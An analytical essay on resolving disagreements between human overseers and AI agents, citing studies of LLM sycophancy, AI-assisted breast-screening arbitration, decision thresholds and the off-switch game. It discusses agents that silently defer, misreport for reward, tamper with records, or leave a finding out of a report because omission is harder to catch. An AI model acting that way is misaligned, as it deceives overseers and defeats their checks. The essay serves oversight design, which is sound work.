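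When the claim came with the question, the five models gave the wrong answer 17% to 60% of the time, averaged over five kinds of pressure. The wording had an unexpected effect.

| How the user presents the wrong answer | Models that adopt it, on average |
|---|---|
| States it flatly | 58% |
| Claims to be an authority | 45% |
| Says that other people agree | 40% |
| Says that they believe it | 30% |
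| Says that they are very confident of it | 24% |

Rewording the messages changed the order of the last few rows, but a flat statement always ranked first. Perhaps a model treats a flat statement as one of the facts in the question, and an expression of confidence as an opinion it may weigh. An overseer can distort an agent's reading without pressuring it, just by writing "the feed is 90, please confirm".

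Having already answered a question didn't reliably keep the models from giving way. The rate at which Grok 4.2 gave way fell from 37% to 11%, but Claude Sonnet 4.6's rose from 40% to 51%. The worst results came from yes-or-no questions about pathology slides that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had first answered correctly, where its reasoning then gave way 95.7% of the time.

A model that defers may not say so. In an analysis they call exploratory, Islam and colleagues found that the first sign of deference on the clock images was usually a changed description of the picture. If an overseer then asked for an explanation, the agent might say it had looked again and found the needle at 90.

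None of the five models was among the strongest of late 2026, and even the best read only 17 of the 62 clocks correctly. A model that read the images better might be harder to talk out of a correct answer. The study also dropped every question that a model had answered wrongly, so we can't tell from these rates how well the models distinguish a good correction from a bad one. An agent that never changed its answer would score perfectly but would be useless to an overseer who had caught a real mistake.

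### What an agent's agreement is worth

These rates allow a rough estimate of how much an overseer learns when the agent agrees. Suppose the overseer has read 90 and, for some reason, thinks it just as likely to be wrong as right. Let a be the probability that the agent reads the same gauge correctly, q the probability that it makes the overseer's mistake by itself, and s the probability that it gives up its own reading when it hears a different one. Then

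P(agent agrees | overseer right) = a + (1 − a)s

P(agent agrees | overseer wrong) = q + (1 − q)s

Agreement between the agent and the overseer multiplies the odds that the overseer's reading is right by a/q, where a is the chance that the agent reads the data correctly and q is the chance that it makes the same misreading as the overseer. If a is 93%, the figure from Graesser and Xu, and a third of the agent's misreadings match the overseer's, q is about 2.3%. In the table, s comes from the cases in which Islam and colleagues' models had already answered.

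| Agent | s | Agreement favours the overseer by | Chance that the overseer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any, if it reports before hearing the overseer's figure | 0 | 40 to 1 | 98% |
| Grok 4.2 | 11% | 7 to 1 | 88% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 24% | 3.7 to 1 | 79% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 44% | 2.1 to 1 | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 51% | 1.8 to 1 | 65% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 54% | 1.8 to 1 | 64% |

The exact values are rough, because the models gave in on pathology and mathematics, not on gauges, and I assumed the same reading accuracy for all of them. But the drop from 40 to about 2 is so large that there would still be a drop even if the inputs changed considerably.

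An agent's disagreement is equally strong evidence whether or not it has heard the overseer's figure, provided it gives way equally often when its own reading is right and when it is wrong. Hearing the figure multiplies both chances of disagreement by 1 − s, where s is the chance of giving way, so the factor cancels in the likelihood ratio. If the agent sticks to 100 after hearing 90, that is still evidence against the overseer by about 14 to 1. So the overseer should give continued disagreement full weight but discount a change of answer to match the overseer's own.

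The simplest remedy is to have the agent record its reading first and keep that record. If the agent later changes its mind without new evidence, the first figure is the one to use. Even if the agent and the overseer agree on what the gauge shows, the gauge may be wrong.

### Which checks help

Several of these studies also tried to reduce the errors they had measured.

| Check | Source | Measured effect |
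|---|---|---|
| Zoom in on the gauge and calculate proportions with code | Graesser and Xu | Wrong readings fell from 14% to 7% |
| Reason for longer before answering | Kelly and colleagues | Gemini 4 Carbon's chance of getting a whole group right every time rose from 55% to 98% in mathematics, but only from 67% to 70% on visual questions |
| Tell the agent to check briefly whether each result is what it expected | Kraishan | None: two Claude models noticed 61% of quiet errors without the instruction and 60% with it |
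| Tell the agent to use further tool calls when results conflict with what it knows | Yang and colleagues | Adoption of false results fell from 75% to 70% for searches and from 40% to 30% for calculations |
| Attach a label that rates the search result's reliability as low | Yang and colleagues | Adoption fell from 75% to 70% |
| Make the tool return its intermediate evidence, and verify that before accepting the result | Liu and colleagues | The share of wrong results that reached the final answer fell by 21 to 26 percentage points |

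Telling an agent to be careful achieves little. The instruction that worked somewhat better tells the agent to collect more evidence, whereas Kraishan's asks it to reflect on a result it already has. However, the two studies also used different models and tasks. Yang and colleagues tried a third instruction, telling models to compare each result with what they already knew. It reduced the adoption of false search results further, to 68%, but the models also began to doubt good evidence, so their accuracy with true results fell from 94% to 91%.

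Training didn't solve the problem either. The best result from four common methods was a fall from 83% to 78% in one model, again with some loss of accuracy. Yet the models seem to contain the information needed to do better. In three models, a probe on the activations told false calculations from true ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.993. The test used only one artificial kind of error, so it doesn't show that a probe would recognise a biased flow meter.

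Islam and colleagues took agents that had given in to a user's incorrect claim, restored their original reasoning, and had them answer again with the claim still in view. This recovered the right answer in 79.2% of cases on mathematical figures but only 31.4% on pathology slides, where there is little reasoning to restore. Reading a gauge is probably more like reading a pathology slide, which is another reason to keep the agent's first reading rather than try to persuade the agent to return to it.

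Wang and colleagues' annotator judged that an independent reviewer who read the unused evidence could have caught 74% of the errors in their failed runs, and that checking the agent's beliefs against the actual state of the system could have caught 43%. Nobody has rerun the tasks with these controls in place. An AI reviewer may also make the same errors as the first model. In Kelly and colleagues' study, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question.

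The largest measured improvement in handling false results came from checking a tool's work. One of Liu and colleagues' agents had to measure the area covered by the small vehicles in an aerial image, and its tool returned 507 square metres. The tool also had to return the outline it had drawn around the vehicles, and the verifier found that the outline included a swimming pool. The corrected outline gave an area of 34 square metres, which was within the accepted range.

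The plant could similarly ask its agent to report each number with a cropped photograph of the display, the time and the instrument's label. An overseer could then spot a misreading or a figure from the wrong pipe in a few seconds, but these details would not reveal a faulty transmitter.

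## How people read, and how they settle disputes with an AI

An overseer who checks the agent's photograph of a display may also misread it, or wrongly reject the agent's reading. The best evidence on how people handle such disagreements comes from breast screening, where an AI and a radiologist read the same X-ray and a panel decides between them if they disagree. Over the next few years, doctors learn which of the women had cancer.

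In Britain, two people normally read each mammogram (a breast X-ray) and decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. Disputed cases go to arbitration. Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer the readers recall, and specificity is the share of women without cancer they don't recall.

### What arbitration does to an AI's findings

Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, examined what would happen if an AI from Google replaced the second reader. They took old mammograms of 50,000 women from two London centres and kept 45,602 after exclusions, mostly for images the AI couldn't process. One arm of the study used the two human readers' original decisions, and the other used the first reader's decision and the AI's.

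Twenty-two accredited readers, working in pairs, then arbitrated 8,732 cases under their own centre's rules. One centre arbitrates only disagreements, while the other arbitrates every case in which at least one reader wants a recall. Each pair looked at the current mammogram and any earlier one before seeing the first reader's opinion and the areas the AI had marked.

A woman counted as having cancer if doctors diagnosed it within 39 months, as they did for 723 women. Doctors found 352 of the cancers at the original screening, 136 between screenings, and 235 at the next round three years later. In the table, a woman counts as recalled before arbitration if either reader flagged her.

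| | Two people, before | Two people, after | Person and AI, before | Person and AI, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 91.3% | 96.5% | 88.2% | 96.8% |
| Sensitivity, cancers caught at the original screening | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Sensitivity, cancers that surfaced between screenings | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| Sensitivity, cancers found at the next round | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |

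The AI arm began with more false alarms than the human arm, but arbitration brought the number down to about the same level. Overall sensitivity was 49.2% with the AI and 48.0% without it, so replacing a reader did no measurable harm. The AI's main attraction was that it might catch cancers earlier, but arbitration removed most of that advantage. Before arbitration, the AI arm flagged about a third of the cancers that surfaced later, but after arbitration it flagged fewer than one in ten. The two centres' rules made little difference to these final results.

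The AI reduced the number of ordinary human readings by 46%, but arbitrations rose by 142% at the centre that arbitrates only disagreements and by 22% at the other. Warren and colleagues estimate that total reading time would still fall by 36% at the first centre and 44% at the second, if an arbitration takes five times as long as an ordinary reading.

### Did the panel err?

The panels dismissed 93 cases that the AI had flagged and that turned out to be cancer. For 84 of these, other experts had recorded where the cancer was.

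| What the AI had marked | Women |
|---|---|
| The cancer and nothing else | 24 |
| The cancer, along with other areas | 20 |
| One of the woman's cancers but not another | 4 |
| Only the wrong place | 36 |

In the 36 cases in the last row, the woman did have cancer, but the panel was right to reject the AI's mark because it was in the wrong place. Counting such cases as successes overstates the AI's performance. It flagged 27% of the cancers that surfaced between screenings and 29% of those found at the next round, but only 16% and 15% if the mark has to be in the right place.

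The panels also correctly dismissed 2,307 of the AI's 3,124 flags on women without cancer. Including the 93 flags they dismissed on women with cancer, they dismissed 2,400 in total, so about one in 26 dismissed flags was on a woman with cancer. Among the women the panels recalled in the AI arm, one in five had cancer, so the panels were good at telling the more worrying cases from the less worrying ones. Still, one in 26 is more than twice the rate among all the women in the study, so the dismissed flags contained some information that nobody used. Whether a risk of about 4% justifies a recall depends on how harmful a missed cancer and a false alarm each are.

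A later diagnosis also doesn't prove that the cancer was visible on the earlier mammogram. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* reviewed cancers diagnosed between screenings in a Swiss programme. When radiologists re-examined the earlier mammograms, they found nothing abnormal in 68.9% of cases. Recalling a woman doesn't guarantee a diagnosis, either. The programme had given 13.5% of these women further tests after the earlier screening without finding the cancer.

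That leaves the 48 cases in the first three rows of the table, in which the panel was shown a correct mark and rejected it, and possibly some of the nine where nobody had recorded the cancer's location. The readers often had reasons. Three quarters of the 93 women had an earlier mammogram, compared with half of all arbitrated cases in the AI arm, and the AI doesn't use earlier images. If a spot hadn't changed in three years, a reader could reasonably worry less about it. The AI had also marked an average of 1.27 wrong areas in each of the 93 cases, compared with 0.12 in women without cancer, and it showed neither a score nor an explanation. A panel often had to pick out one correct mark among several wrong ones without knowing which the AI had rated most suspicious.

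Human readers also miss cancers in arbitration. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, an extra review prompted by an AI found 11 cancers that routine reading had missed, four of which had already been through arbitration.

### Does it matter who raised the flag?

A Swedish trial with nearly 55,000 women suggests that panels take a flag less seriously when it comes from an AI. Two radiologists and an AI read each mammogram, and a panel discussed every case that any of them flagged. The first two columns of figures come from AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, and the last column is their product.

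| Flagged by | Recalled by the panel | Cancer among those recalled | Cancers found per 100 flagged cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 14.2% | 3.4% | 0.5 |
| The AI only | 4.6% | 22% | 1.0 |
| Both radiologists | 57.2% | 2.5% | 1.4 |
| The AI and one radiologist | 38.6% | 25% | 9.7 |
| All three | 82.6% | 34.2% | 28.2 |

The panel was more likely to recall a woman when two radiologists had flagged her case than when the AI and one radiologist had, although cases flagged by the AI and one radiologist yielded almost seven times as many cancers per flagged case. Karin Dembrower, who led the study, says in Capio S:t Göran's *10 gånger fler cancerfall hittas när AI har flaggat en mammografiundersökning* that radiologists tend to agree with each other because they see the same things. If so, a second radiologist's agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, just as agreement between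 two language models is weak evidence when they share the same errors.

The AI's errors seem to differ in kind from people's. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* (van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues, 2025) found that cancers missed by an AI had a median size of 9 millimetres, compared with 21 millimetres for those missed by people, though the study had only 26 cases.

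The Swedish figures don't prove that the panel distrusted the AI. Dembrower's team acknowledges that the AI may flag signs that are harder for people to see. If so, the panel would have rejected the same marks from a colleague.

*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) tested this with mammograms of 220 women. Five radiologists and a commercial AI read the mammograms first. Four other radiologists then saw the marks, which all looked alike, and could accept them, reject them or add their own. Whether a case's marks came from the AI or a person was random, and so was whether the second reader knew the source.

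When the first reading was wrong, the odds that the second reader overturned it were about twice as high if that reading came from the AI. Second readers also corrected errors more often when they knew the source of the first reading, in 19.1% of cases compared with 13.6% when they didn't.

The first result may reflect the AI's errors more than the readers' attitude. The researchers had set the AI to match the radiologists' sensitivity, which left its specificity at only 71.5%, compared with 84.5% for the radiologists. Some of its many false alarms were easy to recognise. Second readers rejected 63% of those caused by large, harmless calcium deposits, but only 21% of those caused by benign masses. Even with the extra corrections, final decisions were less accurate after an AI reading (80.8%) than after a human one (85.0%). The sample contained 95 cancers among 220 women, whereas ordinary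 screening finds about six per 1,000, so the readers were probably more alert than usual.

The second readers also rejected 13 correct AI marks on cancers but no correct marks by a radiologist. Distrust of the AI can't explain all 13 rejections, because in six of them the reader didn't know that the mark came from an AI. Most of these cancers were small masses or faint asymmetries, so their appearance probably mattered more than who had marked them.

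### When people follow a wrong AI

People can also trust an AI too much. In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers with a median of 14 years' experience interpreted 60 mammograms while a device tracked their eyes. Six weeks later, they read the same cases with an AI that marked suspicious areas and scored each one. The researchers had chosen the cases so that the AI missed the cancer in 14 and raised a false alarm in another 14.

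In the cases where the AI missed the cancer, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. In the cases where it raised a false alarm, specificity unexpectedly rose from 21% to 39%, possibly because the AI's scores reassured the readers. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram on which the AI marked three areas with scores of only 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers had wrongly flagged something on it without the AI, but only two did with it.

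The eye-tracking data suggest that readers searched less when the AI flagged nothing. On the cancers that the AI missed, they made 0.44 fixations a second instead of 0.47. This change is small compared with the drop in sensitivity, so readers may also have noticed suspicious areas and then dismissed them. Every reader used the AI in the second round, so its effect is hard to separate from the effect of seeing a case again. And since the AI was wrong in nearly half of the cases, the study can't show how often this happens in a clinic.

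Wrong advice can have an even larger effect when the reader has just come to trust the AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and very experienced readers' from 82.3% to 45.5%. So people give up correct readings when an AI suggests wrong ones, much as language models do under pressure from users.

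Advice from a language model can mislead in the same way. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee radiologists chose the right next step for a patient 84.0% of the time when ChatGPT's estimate of cancer risk was sound, and 67.3% of the time when it was wrong by design.

Showing the reader what the AI looked at partly helps. In a study covered by AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, heat maps of the image reduced the share of biased decisions among junior radiologists from 41.7% to 20.0%. Senior radiologists still made biased decisions in about one in six manipulated cases.

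These experiments are designed to catch an AI's mistakes, but most of the time the AI is right. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) found that radiologists detected cancer more accurately with AI support. With that support, they looked at 9.5% of the breast instead of 11.1% and spent 5.4 seconds on the lesions instead of 4.4, according to *Sharper Screening*. This narrower focus helps when the AI marks the right place, but it could also explain why readers miss cancers the AI hasn't marked.

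### Why the same people do both

Over-dismissal mostly occurs when an AI flags something, and over-trust when it flags nothing. A flag gives the reader something to inspect, and since most flags in screening are false, rejecting one is usually correct. When the AI flags nothing, the reader has nothing in particular to inspect. The AI is usually right in these cases, so a reader who searches less carefully seldom finds out what they missed.

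Data from everyday practice fit this pattern. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed 389 radiologists who used an AI to help read more than 100,000 scans for blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists agreed with the AI in 97% of cases when it found no clot and in 84% when it found one. Some of this gap is expected, because most scans show no clot.

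People also make mistakes in combining an AI's opinion with their own. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 227 radiologists estimate the probability of disease from chest X-rays, with and without an AI's estimate. The AI was more accurate than 78% of them, measured against the combined opinion of five specialists. Radiologists who saw its estimates moved towards them, yet became no more accurate on average. Agarwal and colleagues describe how people combine the two opinions with a formula that, slightly simplified, is

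log odds of disease = d × (own evidence) + b × (AI's evidence)

where both kinds of evidence are also in log odds. If b is smaller than d, the person gives the AI too little weight, and if it is larger, too much. The radiologists gave it too little. They also treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own, although both came largely from the same X-ray.

An invented example shows how these two mistakes interact. Suppose half of all images have a spot, and a radiologist and an AI are each right 80% of the time. If their errors were independent, they would disagree on 32% of images. Because they tend to find the same images difficult, they disagree on only 16%. The table gives the probability that the radiologist's reading is right.

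| | Correct probability | If the radiologist assumes independence | If the radiologist also sets b to 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI agrees | 86% | 94% | 86% |
| The AI disagrees | 50% | 50% | 73% |

A radiologist whose only mistake is to treat the AI's reading as independent of their own will be too confident whenever the AI agrees. If they also give the AI too little weight, the two mistakes cancel, and their confidence is right when the AI agrees. But when it disagrees, they are 73% sure of a reading that has a 50% chance of being right, so they will dismiss the AI too often. They would seem well calibrated in most cases but do badly in the disputes that need arbitration.

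Two other papers support parts of this account. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) finds that people in a different experiment also gave too much weight to their own first assessment. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows mathematically that even informative AI advice can make decisions worse if people ignore how much it overlaps with what they already know.

As the radiologists studied by Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues gained experience with an AI, the share of its reported clots that they rejected fell from 30% in the first year to 12% by the second. They may have learned when the AI was right, or they may have stopped checking, and we can't tell which from the rejection rate alone. Even after five years, some radiologists rejected half of the AI's findings while others accepted nearly all of them, so the average is a poor guide to any particular overseer.

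### What a blind first reading changes

If readers have to record a verdict before seeing the AI's, the absence of an AI flag can't make them search less. Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, used this arrangement with 15,356 women in Germany. Two radiologists read each mammogram and didn't see the AI's result until the panel meeting. Of the 115 cancers found, 10 had been flagged only by the AI, and 13 had been caught by a radiologist but missed by the AI. Four of those 13 were triple-negative, an aggressive type. If the radiologists had seen the AI's results first, they might have searched less and overlooked some of the 13.

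The AI sent 861 extra cases to the panel, which recalled 149 more women to find the 10 extra cancers.

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), a larger German study, examined a system that only partly hid the AI's assessment. In this system, a radiologist first reads the mammogram without seeing any marks. If the radiologist finds nothing but the AI rates the image highly suspicious, an alert prompts a second look. Among about 261,000 women, radiologists saw 2,233 such alerts and accepted 1,077. The accepted alerts led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, or one cancer for every 11 alerts shown.

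In the opposite kind of dispute, a radiologist was suspicious of an image that the AI had labelled normal. The panels discussed 8,032 of these images and found 20 cancers, about one in 400. Here the radiologist could see the AI's label before opening the image, because "normal" appears in the list of cases. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on images with that label and 30 seconds on unclassified ones. The labelled images may just have been easier to read, but an AI's failure to flag a cancer could do the most harm in these cases.

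Having people read first without seeing the AI's answer doesn't stop a panel from later dismissing the AI's correct flags. The original readers in Warren and colleagues' study and the radiologists in the Swedish trial had all reached their conclusions without the AI, and the panels still dismissed most of what it alone had flagged. Hiding the source from the panel might not help either. In Sossavi and colleagues' experiment, readers rejected correct AI marks about equally often whether or not they knew the source, and corrected fewer errors when they didn't know it. That was one small study, but its results support hiding the AI's answer during the first reading and naming the source during arbitration.

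At the plant, the overseer would write down the dial's value before opening the agent's report. If the two readings differed, a third person could look at the photographs, knowing which reading came from the agent and what kinds of mistakes the agent tends to make.

### What doesn't carry over to an agent

The screening AIs gain nothing if a panel accepts their flags. They can mark images but can't alter them, so the panel can assume that the mammogram is authentic and only has to decide what it shows. A panel at the plant couldn't assume that the display was authentic, because if the agent had altered it, it would match the agent's report.

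Later diagnoses also reveal many of the screening panel's mistakes, and most overseers lack that kind of feedback. An overseer who wrongly dismissed an agent's warning about the feed might never learn of the mistake unless someone weighed what the pipe delivered. A language-model agent can also argue for its reading, which the screening AIs can't. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that fluent and confident wording makes people defer more, but none of the studies it reviewed had tested this directly.

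The eye-tracking results are more worrying if the agent does have a stake. Readers coped well with false alarms but missed cancers when the AI didn't flag them. An agent that wanted to hide a low flow might therefore do better to leave it out of its report than to invent a reading that someone could check.

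## Whose reading should prevail, and what to do meanwhile

The overseer at the plant has to decide what to do about the feed before anyone knows whether it is 90 tonnes an hour, as the overseer believes, or 100, as the agent does. Suppose a tank downstream overflows if the feed stays above 95. The overseer can reasonably conclude that the agent has probably misread the transmitter and still shut the feed, because the tank would overflow if the agent were right and the feed kept running.

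### Who is probably wrong

Suppose the agent is wrong 4% of the time about whether the feed is above 95, the overseer is wrong 2% of the time, and their errors are independent. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong:

only the agent wrong: 0.04 × 0.98 = 0.0392

only the overseer wrong: 0.02 × 0.96 = 0.0192

The agent is therefore wrong in 67% of their disagreements (0.0392 / 0.0584). Shared errors raise this percentage. If both were wrong together on 1% of readings, only the agent would be wrong on 3% and only the overseer on 1%, so the agent would be wrong in 75% of disagreements.

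The 67% averages disputes in which only the agent warns with those in which only the overseer does. Once we know who gave the warning, the figure also depends on how often the feed is above 95. A warning from the agent alone multiplies the prior odds of danger by (0.96 × 0.02) / (0.04 × 0.98), or 0.49, and one from the overseer alone multiplies them by 2.04.

| How often the feed is above 95 | Chance of danger if only the agent warns | Chance of danger if only the overseer warns |
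|---|---|---|
| 1 time in 2 | 33% | 67% |
| 1 time in 10 | 5.2% | 18% |
| 1 time in 20 | 2.5% | 9.7% |
| 1 time in 100 | 0.5% | 2.0% |

If the danger is rare, a lone warning is usually a false alarm, even when it comes from the more accurate reader.

### When to shut the feed

Let a needless stop cost 1 and an ignored overflow cost 20. Shutting the feed is the better choice when

20 × P(danger) > 1 × (1 − P(danger))

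which means whenever the danger is more than 1 in 21 likely, or about 4.8%. This threshold is the same whoever gives the warning, although a warning from the better reader reaches it more easily. In the table, the overseer should shut the feed on anyone's warning in the first two rows and on nobody's in the last. If the feed is too high one time in 20, the overseer's own warning is enough but the agent's isn't.

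In the top row, the agent's warning is wrong two times in three, but the overseer should still act on it, because the expected loss is 6.6 (20 × 0.33) if the feed stays open and only 0.67 if it is shut. An overseer who considers only which reading is more likely to be right will leave the feed open.

### If the agent may be lying

The error rates cover only honest mistakes. Suppose there is also a 5% chance that the agent reports "safe" whatever the transmitter shows, because it earns a reward while the feed is running. The chance that it reports "safe" when the feed is dangerously high then rises from 4% to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.04, or 8.8%. If danger was 50% likely beforehand, and the overseer warns of it but the agent doesn't, the chance of danger is now 82% rather than 67%.

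The agent's warnings are still just as strong evidence of danger, because this kind of liar never warns. The agent remains 24 times as likely to warn when there is a danger as when there isn't. If the overseer suspected the agent of wanting the plant to stop, that suspicion would weaken the warnings instead, so an overseer who suspects a lie has to ask what the agent would gain from it.

The calculation changes far more if the agent can alter the transmitter's record and the overseer reads that record too. When the agent and the overseer both report "safe", honest errors alone would leave less than a 0.1% chance of danger, again starting from even odds. With a 5% chance that the agent has made the record show a safe value, the chance of danger rises to 5.0%. That is above the threshold, so the overseer should shut the feed even though the two agree. The 5% chance of tampering is invented,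 and starting from even odds is pessimistic. If the feed were too high only one time in ten, the chance of danger would be about 0.6%.

### When another measurement is worth its cost

Another measurement is useful only if its result could change what the overseer does. Suppose again that only the agent warns, the danger is 33% likely, and a needless stop loses eight hours of production. Shutting the feed now has an expected loss of 5.4 hours. If a technician first checks with an independent portable meter that is wrong 2% of the time, and the overseer follows the result, the expected loss falls to 1.2 hours. The check is therefore worth up to 4.2 hours of production.

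A meter that is wrong 20% of the time would not help here. Even if it showed a safe flow, the chance of danger would still be 11%, and the overseer would have to shut the feed. To be useful in this dispute, the meter has to be wrong less than about 9% of the time.

These sums leave out what might happen during the check. If the plant has a spare tank, operators could send the feed there while the technician takes the measurement. Diverting the feed for half an hour loses at most half an hour of production, and it removes the risk that the original tank overflows before the disagreement is settled.

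Asking a person to look is also a kind of measurement, and disagreement can show when it is worth doing. *Arguing Machines* (Fridman, Ding and colleagues, 2019) gave an early demonstration with two image-recognition networks. It treated one as the main system and sent an image to a person whenever the networks' top guesses differed, which happened for 23.3% of the images. The main network's error rate, counting an image as wrong if the right label wasn't among the network's five best guesses, fell from 8.0% to 2.8%. Sending the same number of randomly chosen images to a person would have reduced it only to 6.2%.

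These figures assume that the person is always right. If people got about 22% of the disputed images wrong, the whole gain would disappear, and disputed images are probably harder than most. The main network's five guesses included the right label in nearly four out of five disputes. But if a missed error is 20 times as bad as a needless call, a call is worth making whenever the chance of an error is above 1 in 21, and here it is 22%. The remaining 2.8% are errors on images where the networks agreed, which this method can't catch.

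Fridman and colleagues also compared the steering of Tesla's Autopilot with that of a second network trained on 420 hours of driving. The comparison predicted 90.4% of the Autopilot disengagements that people had labelled as challenging. In both experiments, the person was not a party to the disagreement. An overseer who is a party to it needs a third reader, or a third instrument if the instruments are in doubt.

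### Rules for deciding who wins

Philosophers and medical ethicists have proposed more general rules for such disputes, but each rule depends on assumptions that may not hold for a flow reading.

| Rule | What has to be true | Does it hold at the plant? |
|---|---|---|
| Give both views equal weight | The parties have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it | No, they read different instruments and one errs twice as often |
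| Defer to the party with the better record | The record covers cases like this one, and that party has no reason to mislead | Possibly for a misreading, but not if the agent gains from a false figure |
| Follow the human | Somebody must answer for the decision and be able to correct the AI | Yes for the decision, but this has no bearing on what the flow is |
| Don't pick a winner | Both may be wrong or partly right, or the dispute is about values | Sometimes, for example if there is a leak, but the feed must still run or stop |

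The equal-weight view comes from a debate about epistemic peers, people who have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it. In an example by the philosopher David Christensen, two friends work out their shares of a restaurant bill in their heads, and one gets 43 dollars and the other 45. On the equal-weight view, each should consider both answers equally likely to be right. If one had got 450, more than the whole bill, the other could dismiss it. An overseer could likewise dismiss a reading of 900 tonnes an hour from a pipe that can carry only 200.

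It is doubtful whether an AI and a person can be peers at all. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) points out that peerhood is already hard to establish between two people, and that ideas such as intelligence and freedom from bias don't carry over well to an AI. For a gauge reading, though, we don't need to settle this, because the calculation above uses error rates. If both rates were 4%, it would give 50%, the equal-weight answer, and if they differed it would give another figure. It is harder to know whether error rates measured on ordinary readings apply to the disputed one.

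The case for deference is strongest when the AI has the better record. Pozzi and colleagues discuss a 2020 paper by Grote and Berens in which a dermatologist and an algorithm classify the same skin lesion differently and are about equally confident. Grote and Berens argue that deferring to the algorithm "would seem like a reasonable choice", since several experts' opinions probably went into its training. One objection is that the clinician may have information the algorithm lacks, such as what the patient said. Another is that a doctor has to explain the treatment to the patient, which is difficult if the only reason is that an algorithm recommended it.

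Letting the human overrule the AI avoids that difficulty, but it doesn't make the human's reading more accurate. In 2022, Kempt and Nagel proposed a compromise in which a disagreement between a doctor and an AI goes to another doctor, much like arbitration in breast screening. At the plant, asking another person wouldn't help if the dial were stuck.

Pozzi and colleagues argue that people shouldn't always try to settle a disagreement by deciding who has more authority on the facts. In their main example, a 75-year-old has a small blood clot in the lung and a history of bleeding. A hypothetical AI system recommends a full dose of blood thinners, while the doctor prefers no treatment and close monitoring. Clinical guidelines allow either, and the patient has had bad experiences with blood thinners. Perhaps neither recommendation is simply wrong.

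Pozzi and Jongsma's *Embracing Human-AI Disagreement in Medicine* describes a doctor who suspects a stomach problem and would send the patient home, while an AI system finds a high probability of a heart problem and advises immediate admission. Pozzi and Jongsma ask which disagreements need resolving at all. A disagreement about the flow in a pipe is different, because the pipe carries a definite amount at any moment. Even in medicine, leaving a disagreement unresolved doesn't remove the need to act, since the patient either gets the drug tonight or doesn't.

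An AI and its overseer can leave a disagreement unresolved if both views lead to the same action, or if one action is clearly better given how uncertain they both are. For example, if missing a heart attack is far worse than an unnecessary night in hospital, the doctor can admit the patient while still thinking the AI is probably wrong. The patient's wishes and the number of free beds should affect the decision to admit, but not anyone's estimate of how likely a heart attack is.

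### An agent that knows something its overseer doesn't

So far the agent has only reported. Some agents can also act, and an agent might have good reason to act without asking if it knows something that its overseer doesn't. A simple model of this is the off-switch game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017. An AI assistant can take an action, switch itself off, or wait and let the person decide. Both want the same outcome, but only the person knows how much the action is worth. If it is worth u and switching off is worth 0, waiting gives the assistant an expected value of

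E[max(u, 0)]

The expected value of waiting is never less than that of acting, E[u], or of switching off. Suppose the action is worth 10 with a probability of 60% and −10 otherwise. Acting has an expected value of 2, while waiting has an expected value of 6 because the person blocks the action when it would do harm.

The result depends on the person knowing at least as much as the assistant about what is at stake. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its example, a person wants to delete some files and knows which version of the operating system is running. The assistant has code for the job and knows whether that code is the old or the new type. All four combinations are equally likely, and the table shows what running the code is worth in each. Not running it is worth 0.

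| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person has to decide without knowing whether the code is old or new. Their best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which gives an average payoff of (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1. The pair does better if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. The person still agrees only on version 2.0, and the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 7/4. So an assistant that shares the person's goals can have good reason to act without asking, even when that person is perfectly rational.

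However, this reason disappears if the assistant can tell the person which type of code it has. The person can then run the code only in the two cases where it helps, for an average of (3 + 5) / 4 = 2, and the assistant can always leave the decision to them. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if one party can communicate everything it has observed, the other can make every decision without any loss.

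Partial measures are less reliable. Garber and colleagues show that giving the person more information, or giving the assistant less, can make the best assistant defer less often. Letting the two exchange limited messages can have the same effect, although it never lowers the best achievable payoff. An overseer therefore shouldn't assume that having more information will make the assistant more willing to defer.

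At the plant, everything the agent has observed may fit into one line, such as "the transmitter shows 100". It can send that line with a photograph and leave the decision to the overseer. The proofs assume that asking has no downside, so the case for acting alone is stronger if the overseer is asleep or the tank will overflow in ten seconds.

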